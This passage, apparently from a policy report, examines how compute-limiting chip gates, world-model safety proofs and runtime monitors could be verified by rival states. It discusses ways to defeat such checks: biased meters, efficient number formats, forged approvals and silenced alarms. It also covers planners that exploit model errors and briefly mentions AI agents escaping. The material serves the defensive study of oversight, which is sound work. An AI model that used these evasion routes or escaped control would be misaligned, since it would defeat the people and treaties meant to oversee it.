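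Even low rates can protect an election. If a share *v* of voters check and complain, and a cheat alters *k* votes at random, the chance that nobody complains is

(1 − *v*)ᵏ.

With *v* at 6.6%, a cheat has about an even chance of altering 10 votes without a complaint, but only a 3% chance of altering 50. A cheat who can guess which voters never check will do better. The authorities must also take complaints seriously, even though any single voter may have misremembered a choice. Swiss cantons therefore have to tell the auditors the number and type of anomalies that voters report.

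By the same formula, spot checks would work much better on the cluster gate if the chips needed a separate approval for each batch of work instead of one for the whole run. A run of 10²⁵ operations in batches of 10¹⁸ needs ten million approvals, so an inspector who examined one in every 100,000 at random would see about 100. An operator who forged the approvals would almost certainly be caught, as long as the inspector can tell a forged approval from a real one.

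### Warheads and information barriers

If two nuclear states agree to dismantle warheads, the inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. Measuring the radiation coming through the container's walls would confirm this, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how the host builds its weapons.

An information barrier is a device that takes a measurement and hides the readings. A detector inside a shielded box records the radiation, and a small computer tests whether the readings show agreed features, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. The box then shows only a green or red light.

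The host worries that the box stores the readings or leaks them, perhaps through tiny delays before the light comes on. The inspector worries that a hidden switch turns the light green whenever the host wants. Specialists call the host's examination of the box "certification" and the inspector's "authentication", and the two conflict. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host will not let the inspector take it home and open it, because secrets may remain in its memory.

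The inspector can address this problem by choosing equipment at random. The host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine away to dismantle. A single rigged box has only a one-in-ten chance of being used for the measurement, while rigging all ten gives the inspector nine opportunities to find the alteration. The method fails if the inspector's laboratory cannot detect the alteration.

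The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway later designed and built a prototype together, but no information barrier has been used on a warhead under a treaty.

#### A comparison that reveals nothing

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a different method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The inspector has a reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile the inspector chose, and wants to know whether another object matches it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to detectors behind it. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in the way, so the raw counts would form a secret picture of the warhead.

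The host hides the picture by secretly preloading every detector with counts. Suppose a genuine warhead lets an average of 300 neutrons through to a certain detector, and the parties have agreed on a total of 1,000. The host preloads that detector with about 700, and the measurement adds about 300. The expected total is 1,000 at every detector, so the inspector sees a uniform field.

Random noise reveals nothing either, provided the preload varies as a neutron count does. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Independent Poisson counts with means 700 and 300 add up to a Poisson count with mean 1,000, and so do counts with means 400 and 600. The totals therefore have the same distribution whatever the warhead looks like.

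If a fake let 400 neutrons through to the detector above, the total would be about 1,100 instead of the expected 1,000. The normal spread is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, so the excess of 100 would stand out at roughly three times the spread. With ten times as many neutrons, the excess would be about ten times the spread.

The host could try to preload one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A host that has prepared one set for the fake and one for the genuine warhead has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the arrangement it needs. The chance of getting it in all of five independent rounds is 1 in 32.

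The 2014 work was a computer simulation. Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico carried out the comparison in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and had no electronics in which anyone could hide a switch.

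#### A detector built from a 1970s processor

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, and its smallest features are hundreds of times larger than those of a modern chip. Its designers did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have built in a way to cheat.

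A host could still put a modern chip inside an old casing. To check for this, an inspector can open a few samples, look at them under an ordinary microscope, and compare them with the map of the 6502's transistors that enthusiasts have already published.

A processor this slow could do part of the cluster gate's work. If each of the cluster's 10,000 chips runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second and requests approval every 10¹⁸ operations, the gate receives ten requests per second. A 6502 running at a million cycles per second has 100,000 cycles for each request, which is plenty to add two large numbers and compare the result with *L*. Checking the signature on a licence would take far longer, but the gate does that only once per job.

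| Equipment | How far it has come |
|---|---|
| Simple neutron detectors | Inspectors used them under the INF, START and New START treaties |
| Information barriers | Prototypes and demonstrations |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Simulation in 2014, laboratory test on metal cubes in 2016 |
| Detector with a 6502 | Laboratory prototype |

The equipment that treaties did use performed much easier checks. Under the INF treaty of 1987, American inspectors measured neutrons outside Soviet missile canisters to distinguish a permitted missile with one warhead from a banned one with three. New START, which ran until February 2026, let inspectors confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear gave off no suspicious radiation. Neither measurement revealed much about a warhead's design, so the host had little reason to hide the readings. Under the INF treaty, the host could also examine the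 inspectors' equipment when it arrived, and between inspections the equipment stayed in a store that could be opened only with both sides present.

### Chips that enforce a rule

Petrie and colleagues propose guarding each AI chip with a second processor inside the same enclosure. This processor would follow any set of rules that carries the right digital signatures, so whoever holds the signing keys in effect decides the rules.

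*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only supply evidence, and each state decides for itself how to respond to a breach. In the other, the chips automatically enforce a common set of rules, which the parties change through signed updates.

The number of signatures needed for an update determines who has power over the chips. If an update needs *k* signatures from *n* states, any *k* states can impose new rules on the rest, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block a change. If three of five states must sign, any three could ban the other two from training anything. If all five must sign, no state could be outvoted, but any one could block the repair of a dangerous security flaw. The states could reduce this problem by requiring every signature for a change to the rules and fewer for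 a repair, if they can agree on what counts as a repair.

Every state could read the second processor's public design, test it and check proofs about it. But a state also has to find out whether the chips in the cluster match that design, and the company or country that makes them may be a rival's ally.

#### Comparing chips with their plans

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) compared four chips with the files a factory had used to make them. The chips' smallest features measured 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Because altering finished chips was impractical, one team secretly altered the files in 40 places instead. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to look for differences between the pictures and the files.

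The searchers found 37 of the 40 alterations (92.5%). The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four kinds tested. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a circuit, or about one for every 3,000 cells.

This is encouraging for a small guardian processor made with older technology. Checking one with 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms, which people could examine one by one. The AI chip beside it would also need checking, because a hidden path in that chip could let work bypass even a guardian that works as intended. That check would be much harder. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and much finer features than any chip in the experiment. At the same rate, a chip with ten billion cells would produce more than three million false alarms, and the searchers would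 probably miss more of the real alterations. The AI chip's maker would also have to hand over design files that it regards as trade secrets.

The comparison also destroys the chips, so inspectors have to work from samples. If 1% of the chips in a cluster have an alteration that the microscope always reveals, a random sample of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. The inspectors should take their samples from the racks, because a dishonest operator could send them good chips from a warehouse. They also have to trust the design, since a chip built from design files that contain a backdoor would match those files exactly. Some attacks change the electrical properties of a few transistors without changing the visible layout, so inspectors would need additional methods to find them.

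*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers both separate monitoring devices attached to AI chips and security features inside the chips. With a separate device, each state could help build and test the part it relies on, and the chipmaker could keep its design secret. Much of this technology still needs to be developed and tested against attackers.

Human inspectors may have to do much of the work until rival parties have equipment they both trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips and moving later to tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Inspectors on site can see a new cable or a missing seal, but they also learn more about the host's business than a sealed processor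 would reveal.

### Access, time, skill and the power to stop

The Swiss flaws came to light soon after the code became available. Accredited examiners, commissioned by the cantons or the system's operator under the old rules, had looked at the system before but had not exposed them. Lewis and colleagues, Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern each found the shuffling flaw independently, which suggests that it was not especially hard for a specialist in voting cryptography to see and that the earlier examiners were the wrong people to look for it.

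The terms of access also mattered. Swiss Post required people who wanted the code to accept a confidentiality agreement that barred them from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the code's owners. Lewis and colleagues never signed up and worked from a copy circulating online. The Federal Chancellery (2022) now requires the cantons to offer the code without registration, and anyone may run it and publish the flaws they find. The explanatory report recommends publishing the code about six months before use. The operator of a cluster could not expect a rival state's best cryptographers to give up their right to report a fault.

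None of this would have protected an election if the authorities had ignored the researchers. The Chancellery must authorise internet voting separately for each vote, so it can withhold permission without going to court. Internet voting may also cover at most 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the country's, excluding citizens abroad and some disabled voters, which limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. Arms inspectors have no comparable power. They report what they saw, and their government can then protest, retaliate or leave the treaty.

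Chips whose permission to run expires unless several states renew it would give those states a power like the Chancellery's. But the Swiss could stop internet voting with little disruption because everybody could still vote on paper, and an enforcement system has no such substitute. If the states switch off a faulty gate and leave the chips running, anyone can train a dangerous model until the gate is repaired. If they stop the chips as well, every licensed company loses its computing power, which gives a state that wants to hurt a rival's industry a motive to report faults that do not exist. The states would have to settle in advance who may declare a fault, what evidence they must show, and which jobs may continue in the meantime.

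## Evidence on whether the world model is faithful

A rival state that had inspected every chip and cable in the cluster would still have to judge whether the world model is accurate, because the proof assumes that it is.

### What the guarantee promises

For a meter that nobody has tested, modellers may know only a range in which its error probably lies. A credal set *C* therefore contains a probability distribution for every possibility they want to allow for. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of distributions over what may happen next. The guarantee then reads:

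*For every distribution P in C, P(violation) ≤ ε.*

Even the worst member of the set has to meet the limit, so it does not matter which member describes the world, as long as one of them does. If none fits exactly, the guarantee weakens by the size of the gap. Let *P\** be the true distribution, let *P* be the closest member of *C*, and let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Then

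*P\**(violation) ≤ *P*(violation) + *d* ≤ ε + *d*.

If ε is one in a million and *d* is 0.05, the true chance of a violation could be just over 5%. A proof checker can confirm ε, but *d* depends on the world, and no proof can establish it. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis therefore treats the models as the root of trust and proposes that teams of people audit them. A reader who summarised davidad's original plan wrote that the set of models "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality".

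Enlarging the set of distributions makes it more likely to contain the true one, but also makes the test harder to pass, because the worst case in the larger set is at least as bad as in the original. A set of every conceivable distribution would certainly include the true one, but almost no system could meet the limit for all of them except one that never acts.

### A gate that reads power meters

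The earlier proof for the cluster gate assumed an exact count of operations. Suppose instead that the gate estimates each job's size from the electricity it uses, and that in the model every reading is within 5% of the true size. The gate then stops any unlicensed job whose reading reaches 0.95*L*. Under this model, no unlicensed job can exceed *L*, because a job larger than *L* would give a reading above 0.95*L* and the gate would already have stopped it.

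Now suppose some meters can read 12% low. A job of size *T* gives a reading of 0.88*T*, which stays under 0.95*L* until *T* reaches about 1.08*L*. An unlicensed job can therefore exceed the limit by almost 8%. The certificate still passes, because every step in it follows from the assumption that meters read at most 5% low.

The designers can widen the set to allow for errors of 12% in either direction, which lowers the refusal line to 0.88*L*. But a meter that reads 12% high will show 0.88*L* for a job of 0.79*L*, so the gate may stop honest customers whose jobs are well within the limit. If the model allows an error of δ, the refusal line is (1 − δ)*L*, and the gate may refuse lawful jobs of (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) × *L* or more.

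| Error allowed | Gate refuses readings from | Lawful jobs at risk from |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95*L* | 0.90*L* |
| 12% | 0.88*L* | 0.79*L* |
| 30% | 0.70*L* | 0.54*L* |

A company with a job of 0.8*L* will want the narrow set, while a rival state that fears cheating will want a wide one. Better meters would help both, because even a narrow set would then contain the truth.

### The dispute over modelling the physical world

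With a power meter, there is only one error to bound, but more ambitious plans need models of cells, machines and people. Critics doubt that anyone can build these models well enough for a proof to be worth much. A 2024 online critique of both Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and the Guaranteed Safe AI framework argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules for deriving how a complex system will behave. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms. The critic argued that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years.

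Perfect laws would not be enough either, because a prediction also needs starting conditions, which can be hard to measure. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity cannot be determined from physics alone, because it depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow cautiously for uncertainty. The critic objected that collecting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling, and that the paper has no worked-out method for doing so.

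One of the criticized authors replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts (a chemical bond involves fewer than 10). The author added that engineers have formal models based on these laws and can design new systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another participant answered that scientists rarely derive everyday phenomena from the basic laws without help from experiments. For example, someone who knew quantum theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze could not work out what kinds of ice form under pressure. This is a serious difficulty for a proof, because a proof needs a bound on the error of each approximation, and experiments supply only evidence for such a bound.

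The point about design is stronger, and the critique also overlooked some modest proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without any model of the human body, though it will miss any pathogen not on the list. But the critic's objection applies fully to another system in the same paper, which uses a model of how molecules cause disease to judge whether the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a set bound.

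Software can raise the same problem. Another participant asked how anyone could prove that a series of ordinary requests from a program will never trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's database. Proving that a program harms nothing else requires a model of everything it can reach, while proving that it obeys a rule about its own behaviour requires a model of just the program and the machine it runs on. The cluster gate needs only the second kind of proof, but a policy meant to protect the whole world from dangerous AI needs the first.

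#### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software testing tool that about a million developers use, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a developer who proves a system safe relative to a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because the developer must now convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or would not arise. He supports formal verification as one method among several.

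Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps outsiders, because a rival state can dispute a written claim such as "every meter is accurate to within 5%" but not an assumption that an engineer never wrote down. But a published list of threats would also make many assumptions explicit. The formal model adds something only where the proof covers cases that people working through a list would miss.

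They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. But an AI could carry out such plans without the kind of model a safety guarantee needs, which people must be able to audit beforehand and which must cover every way the plan could go wrong. The AI can adjust its plan as it sees what happens, and it needs to predict only the course it has chosen. Its knowledge may also be in a neural network that nobody can read.

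#### Quantum chemistry and cautious models

According to the same reader's summary, davidad's plan calls for a model with several levels, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to everyday objects at the top. Someone with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation objected that the field is nowhere near ready. Chemists cannot reliably use such simulations to predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Simulating a cube one nanometre across can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days, and a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁸ such cubes.

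Defenders of the approach reply that the model only has to predict the quantities that the safety rule mentions, for the actions the system can take. Similarly, engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. If the model cannot rule out harm, the system does not act. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and proving that the rule holds for all of them, instead of predicting which one the person will choose. The proof for the gate that counts operations already does this, since it holds whatever jobs people submit.

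The disagreement is about how much a system this cautious could still do. One sceptic argued that the quantities in a safety rule may depend on almost anything in the world, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting everything. That is false for bridges but may be close to the truth for new drugs, and a cautious enough model would reject nearly all new drugs, including the useful ones. Another sceptic doubted that anyone could use the method to prove a robot factory safe, and thought a factory was about the least a useful system should be able to handle.

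### A verified aircraft warning system

Verification of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system shows how far a proof about physical objects can go when people understand the physics well. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) summarises the safety theorem for the first of the verified models, which has this form:

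(*init* ∧ *L*⁻¹) → [((*advisory*; ?*L*⁻¹ ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\*] *nocol*

Here *L*⁻¹ (unrelated to the cluster's limit) means that the current advice is safe, so that a pilot who follows it will need no further advice. The part in square brackets is a loop, and the star means that it may repeat any number of times. On each pass, the system either issues new advice that satisfies *L*⁻¹ or keeps the old advice, then the pilot accelerates up or down, and then both aircraft move. The theorem is that if the encounter starts with safe advice and some simple conditions in *init* hold, no run of the loop ends in a collision.

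The proof depends on assumptions about the pilot, such as how quickly the pilot reacts, and these can fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of an older warning system's instruction to climb. The formula also leaves out errors in measuring the other aircraft's position, and it gives no guarantee for aircraft that are already too close when the encounter begins. Early models assumed that the other aircraft would hold its course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

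The theorem also assumes that the system issues only advice that passes the test, whereas the real ACAS X looks up its advice in large tables that its designers computed in advance. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, who verified the first models, compared their results with a development version of ACAS X and found situations in which its advice conflicted with their theorem. Although the model was incomplete, it was useful here because engineers could use it to identify situations to investigate.

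Collision avoidance is an easier case than AI enforcement in one important respect. Both pilots want to avoid a collision, so neither is trying to make the model's assumptions fail.

### Checks while the system runs

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), by André Platzer, describes ModelPlex, a method he developed with Stefan Mitsch to test whether a model still fits a machine while the machine is running. From a verified model, ModelPlex derives a monitor, a program that takes two successive observations and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. If none does, the model no longer matches the world. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the monitor is correct, so the safety result applies as long as the observations pass. A monitor can also check a controller's decisions before they take effect, so the controller itself can remain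 unproved.

The model of the cluster might include the rule that a meter's running total never falls and never rises faster than the chips can draw power. If the total drops from 60 to 55, no run of the model produces that change, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Sensor errors make this harder. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to handle them. In the power example, such a monitor would have to check whether any true value within the permitted error could account for the readings. It would not detect a meter that always reads 12% low, because the readings would look like those of a smaller job on an accurate meter. A second meter on the same supply could expose the fault. Suppose one meter shows 88 and the other 100. If both were accurate to within 5%, the reading of 88 would mean a true value between 84 and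 93, and the reading of 100 would mean one between 95 and 105. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one meter has a larger error than the model allows.

Once a monitor detects a mismatch, the proof no longer applies, and something else has to keep the system safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup. Dalrymple's thesis describes a design in which a verifier checks, before every action, that a backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state. If that check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, relying on the check from the previous step. But the previous check used the same model, which may be what failed. The backup's proof should therefore rely on weaker assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars.

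The cluster has an unusually simple backup, because idle chips can't train a model. When the monitor raises an alarm, the gate can stop every unlicensed job without knowing what went wrong. But a developer whose job reached 1.07*L* before the alarm may already have saved the trained model. Outsiders would also need to receive the alarms directly, since a cheating operator would have reason to silence them.

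### The domains ARIA chose

For early applications, Dalrymple's thesis set two conditions that concern the model directly. Scientists should already understand the field well and be able to measure it in enough detail, and small differences in starting conditions should not cause large errors in the predictions. Candidate applications included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and epidemics.

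After its change of direction, the programme started with cybersecurity instead. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA limits its main claim to "operations conducted by sending bits through wires", and argues that the ways to attack a system like this are bounded and could in principle be described completely. People built computers to follow written rules, so a model can be based on those rules. But ARIA acknowledges that the rules for a processor's instructions usually exist only as hundreds of pages of prose, whose ambiguities surface when two implementations disagree.

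The definition excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, supply-chain tampering, and information leaks through physical effects such as power use. According to the call, attacks of the kind it covers account for an estimated 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage comes from attacks outside the model. A dishonest cluster operator would probably use the excluded methods too, because it controls the staff, the configuration and the building.

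In ARIA's interview about the change, Dalrymple's reasons included the need to have an impact sooner and the faster feedback that information technology offers, so the change does not show that physical models were tried and failed. It is still some evidence that people can apply these methods soonest to things they have made themselves. For fields like climate and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify that models are consistent rather than correct. That would expose contradictions between parts of a model, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

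### What outsiders can test for themselves

Outsiders can test a published model without the operator's help if it predicts things they can observe. A rival state could rent time on the cluster through an ordinary company, run a job whose size it knows, and compare the meter reading with the prediction. If the model claims that readings are accurate to within 5%, one reading that is 12% low refutes the claim. Even a thousand accurate readings would support it only for similar jobs on the same meters, and an operator that recognised the test jobs could send them to its best equipment.

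Predictions about rare disasters are much harder to test. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of a disaster is one in a million per year, but the true figure is one in a thousand. Ten years would still pass without the disaster 99% of the time, so its absence would hardly help anyone tell which figure was right. Outsiders would have to test the parts of the model that produce the estimate, such as the failure rates of individual components.

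Outsiders can also look for counterexamples. The plan by davidad includes AI services that search for sequences of events that the model permits but people would find very surprising. These can reveal that a model is too loose, which mainly makes the system less useful. Real events that the model rules out matter more for safety, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Outsiders could look for such events earlier by checking whether the cluster's model allows for each recorded meter fault, power failure and break-in. Ammann wants the programme to build tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

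Rival states could go further and write models of their own. If state 1 has a credal set *C*₁ and state 2 has *C*₂, they can ask the operator to prove the gate safe for both. The guarantee then also covers any mixture of the two. For *P*₁ in *C*₁, *P*₂ in *C*₂ and a weight λ between 0 and 1,

λ*P*₁(violation) + (1 − λ)*P*₂(violation) ≤ λε + (1 − λ)ε = ε.

The states therefore do not have to agree on whose model is better. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related test, which checks whether a machine-learned model gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published.

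The drawback is that any single state could make the gate almost useless. If one state insists that meters may be wrong by 50%, the refusal line falls to 0.5*L*, and lawful jobs above a third of *L* risk being refused. A state might do this on purpose to hold back a rival's industry. The parties would need to agree in advance on what evidence justifies adding a possibility to the set, such as a documented case of a meter with an error that large.

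### Planners that look for the model's errors

A model may be accurate for most plans and still be unsafe to plan with, because a planner does not pick plans at random. Suppose a planner considers *N* random plans, and the model wrongly classes a share *q* of all plans as safe. Suppose also that these plans look especially attractive, because they get good results by means that the model leaves out. The planner will then choose one of them whenever it comes across any, which happens with probability

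1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If *q* is one in a thousand, this chance is 0.1% for a planner that considers one plan, 63% for one that considers 1,000, and more than 99% for one that considers 5,000. It rises even if the planner has no bad intentions. If the errors were unrelated to how attractive a plan looks, the chance would stay at 0.1% however many plans the planner considered.

There is good reason to expect the first case. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure of harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. The same reasoning applies to errors in a world model. The reader who summarised davidad's plan wrote that anything capable of finding the required policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

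Dalrymple's answer is the credal set. A harmful plan fails the test if even one distribution in the set makes the harm likely enough, so the planner would have to find an error that all of them share. This is a much stronger defence than a single model, but it doesn't protect against something that every distribution leaves out. The same reader wanted to see a small example in which only suitably mild policies pass the test, and reported that Dalrymple agreed one should be possible. Another commenter, who had helped write an explanation of the plan two years earlier, complained that there was still no public prototype, even in a simple video game. ARIA later invited proposals for prototypes in video games.

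An enforcement system also has to withstand people who deliberately search for errors in its model. Chips can perform more operations with the same electricity if they use less precise numbers. Suppose a developer finds a number format that yields 20% more operations for the same electricity than the gate's model assumes. Even with perfect meters and the refusal line at 0.95*L*, the developer could then train with up to 1.14*L*. Tests on customers' ordinary jobs might never have revealed the error, because nobody needed to hide operations from a power meter before the gate existed. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues describe how drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so that an earlier safety record no longer applies.

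The designers can respond by assuming that every job uses the most efficient format the chips support. Customers who use the ordinary format would then reach the refusal line at about 0.79*L*, even with perfect meters. The assumption would also fail once somebody found a more efficient format, and the developers with the most to gain from finding one would have no reason to report it.

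## Evidence on whether the rule is fair

Even if the cluster runs the proven program, every meter is accurate and nobody can forge a licence, somebody still has to issue the licences. If the operator holds the signing key, it can license all its own jobs and refuse everyone else's without invalidating the proof.

Suppose *L* is 100 and the operator wants to run a job of 5,000 operations. The operator signs a licence for it, the signature passes the gate's check, and the job runs to the end. When a rival who could not get a licence submits a job of 101 operations, the gate stops it. The invariant holds for both jobs, because it requires only that a job have a licence or stay within *L*.

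An outsider who reads the formal rule may not notice anything wrong, because the rule defines a valid licence as a file whose signature matches a certain public key, which is just a long number. The outsider has to learn from other sources who holds the corresponding private key and why that party signs for some companies and not others.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), each leading AI company has defined levels of dangerous capability at which it will take extra precautions, but the companies chose these levels ad hoc and gave little justification. A company that sets a lenient threshold can honestly report that it complies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that society has never settled how much risk from AI it will accept, so developers who borrow the language of safety and verification may offer only a "veneer of safety". A machine-checked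 proof could make this appearance of safety more convincing, because sceptics who checked the proof would find no errors in it.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

A rule can also treat people harshly without anyone intending it, because whoever writes the code has to decide questions that the law left open. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti showed this in 2013 with speed limits, which are among the simplest laws. They asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports.

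The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of speed limits. Each had two weeks to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets. The researchers asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. Some programmers also had a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

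The commuter seldom drove faster than the law allowed, and was at most 10 miles per hour over. Beyer (2023) reports in *Can We Harness AI?* that the letter-of-the-law group still issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, while the group that followed the intent of the law issued one.

Much of the difference came from how the programmers counted offences. A police officer with a radar gun takes one reading, but the car's sensor took readings continuously, and the law did not specify whether ten readings in a row above the limit were ten offences or one. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the limit, since the car sometimes exceeded it on hills even with cruise control set exactly to the limit.

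The legislators had probably never thought about the question, so these programmers' readings did not necessarily misstate anyone's intention, whereas the faulty translations of mathematics did. An engineer could have written each programmer's reading as a formal rule and proved that the program followed it. The cluster gate could raise the same problem. If a company loses its access after three breaches, and one of its jobs runs over the limit for three batches in a row, somebody must decide whether that was one breach or three.

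The researchers recommended that people with real authority to make rules settle such details, and that the code be open to examination. The 498 tickets are a good argument for publishing the code, because anyone who read the line that counts offences could have predicted them. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under their own programs, almost all said no, though according to Robohub one said yes on condition that she could add a secret exception for herself.

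In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that the police would overlook small breaches. Code removes this leniency unless its designers foresee every case that deserves it. Hartzog and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement in another.

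Leniency matters less in an enforcement system meant to prevent catastrophe. A dangerous training run is more like an assault than like driving at 57 in a 55 zone, and hardly anyone wants the police to overlook a few assaults. But a gate that counts operations also stops harmless jobs. During an epidemic, a hospital might need to train a model that goes 1% over the limit, and a person should be able to approve it. That approval would in effect be a licence, so the operator should not be the one who decides.

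### A welfare rule that was wrong from the start

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple rule can do when a large organisation applies it automatically. The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme in 2015 to save money by recovering supposed overpayments to welfare recipients from as far back as 2010–11. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry begun in 2022, found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

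Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no income for the other 13 fortnights and claims the benefit during them. The student is entitled to the full benefit because they earned nothing in those fortnights. But averaging the year's $13,000 over all 26 fortnights gives an income of $500 a fortnight. By that figure, the student was overpaid $100 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $1,300.

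An expert who wrote a report for the commission explains in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This assumption was especially likely to be wrong for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The division by 26 in the example is correct, and a program that performs it could be proved correct. The error was treating an average as what somebody had actually earned. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and a 2020 settlement with victims came to $1.2 billion. The later government that set up the commission puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

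The department might have found the fault if it had instead tried to prove that averaging always gives the debt prescribed by social security law, because the student above is a counterexample. Outsiders could similarly ask the operator of an AI enforcement system to prove that its detailed rule follows from a treaty or statute. This helps only if such a treaty or statute exists and is itself fair.

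### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Even people who all want a fair rule may be unable to write one that meets every reasonable definition of fairness. This happens when a system has to predict or guess, as an AI monitor does when it reads research plans for signs of a forbidden project.

Suppose the monitor reads the plans of 1,000 companies in country A and 1,000 in country B. In A, 10% of the companies are breaking the rule, and in B 30% are. Four quantities describe how the monitor performs in each country:

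- *p* is the share of companies that are breaking the rule.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accused companies that are guilty.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of guilty companies that the monitor misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of innocent companies that it accuses.

Out of *N* companies, the monitor correctly accuses *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR). For every correct accusation there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of innocent companies accused, and dividing by the number of innocent companies, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives

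FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the monitor has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both countries. In A, it catches 80 of the 100 guilty companies and wrongly accuses 20 of the 900 innocent ones, or 2.2%. In B, it catches 240 of the 300 guilty companies and wrongly accuses 60 of the 700 innocent ones, or 8.6%. An innocent company in B is therefore almost four times as likely to be accused as one in A.

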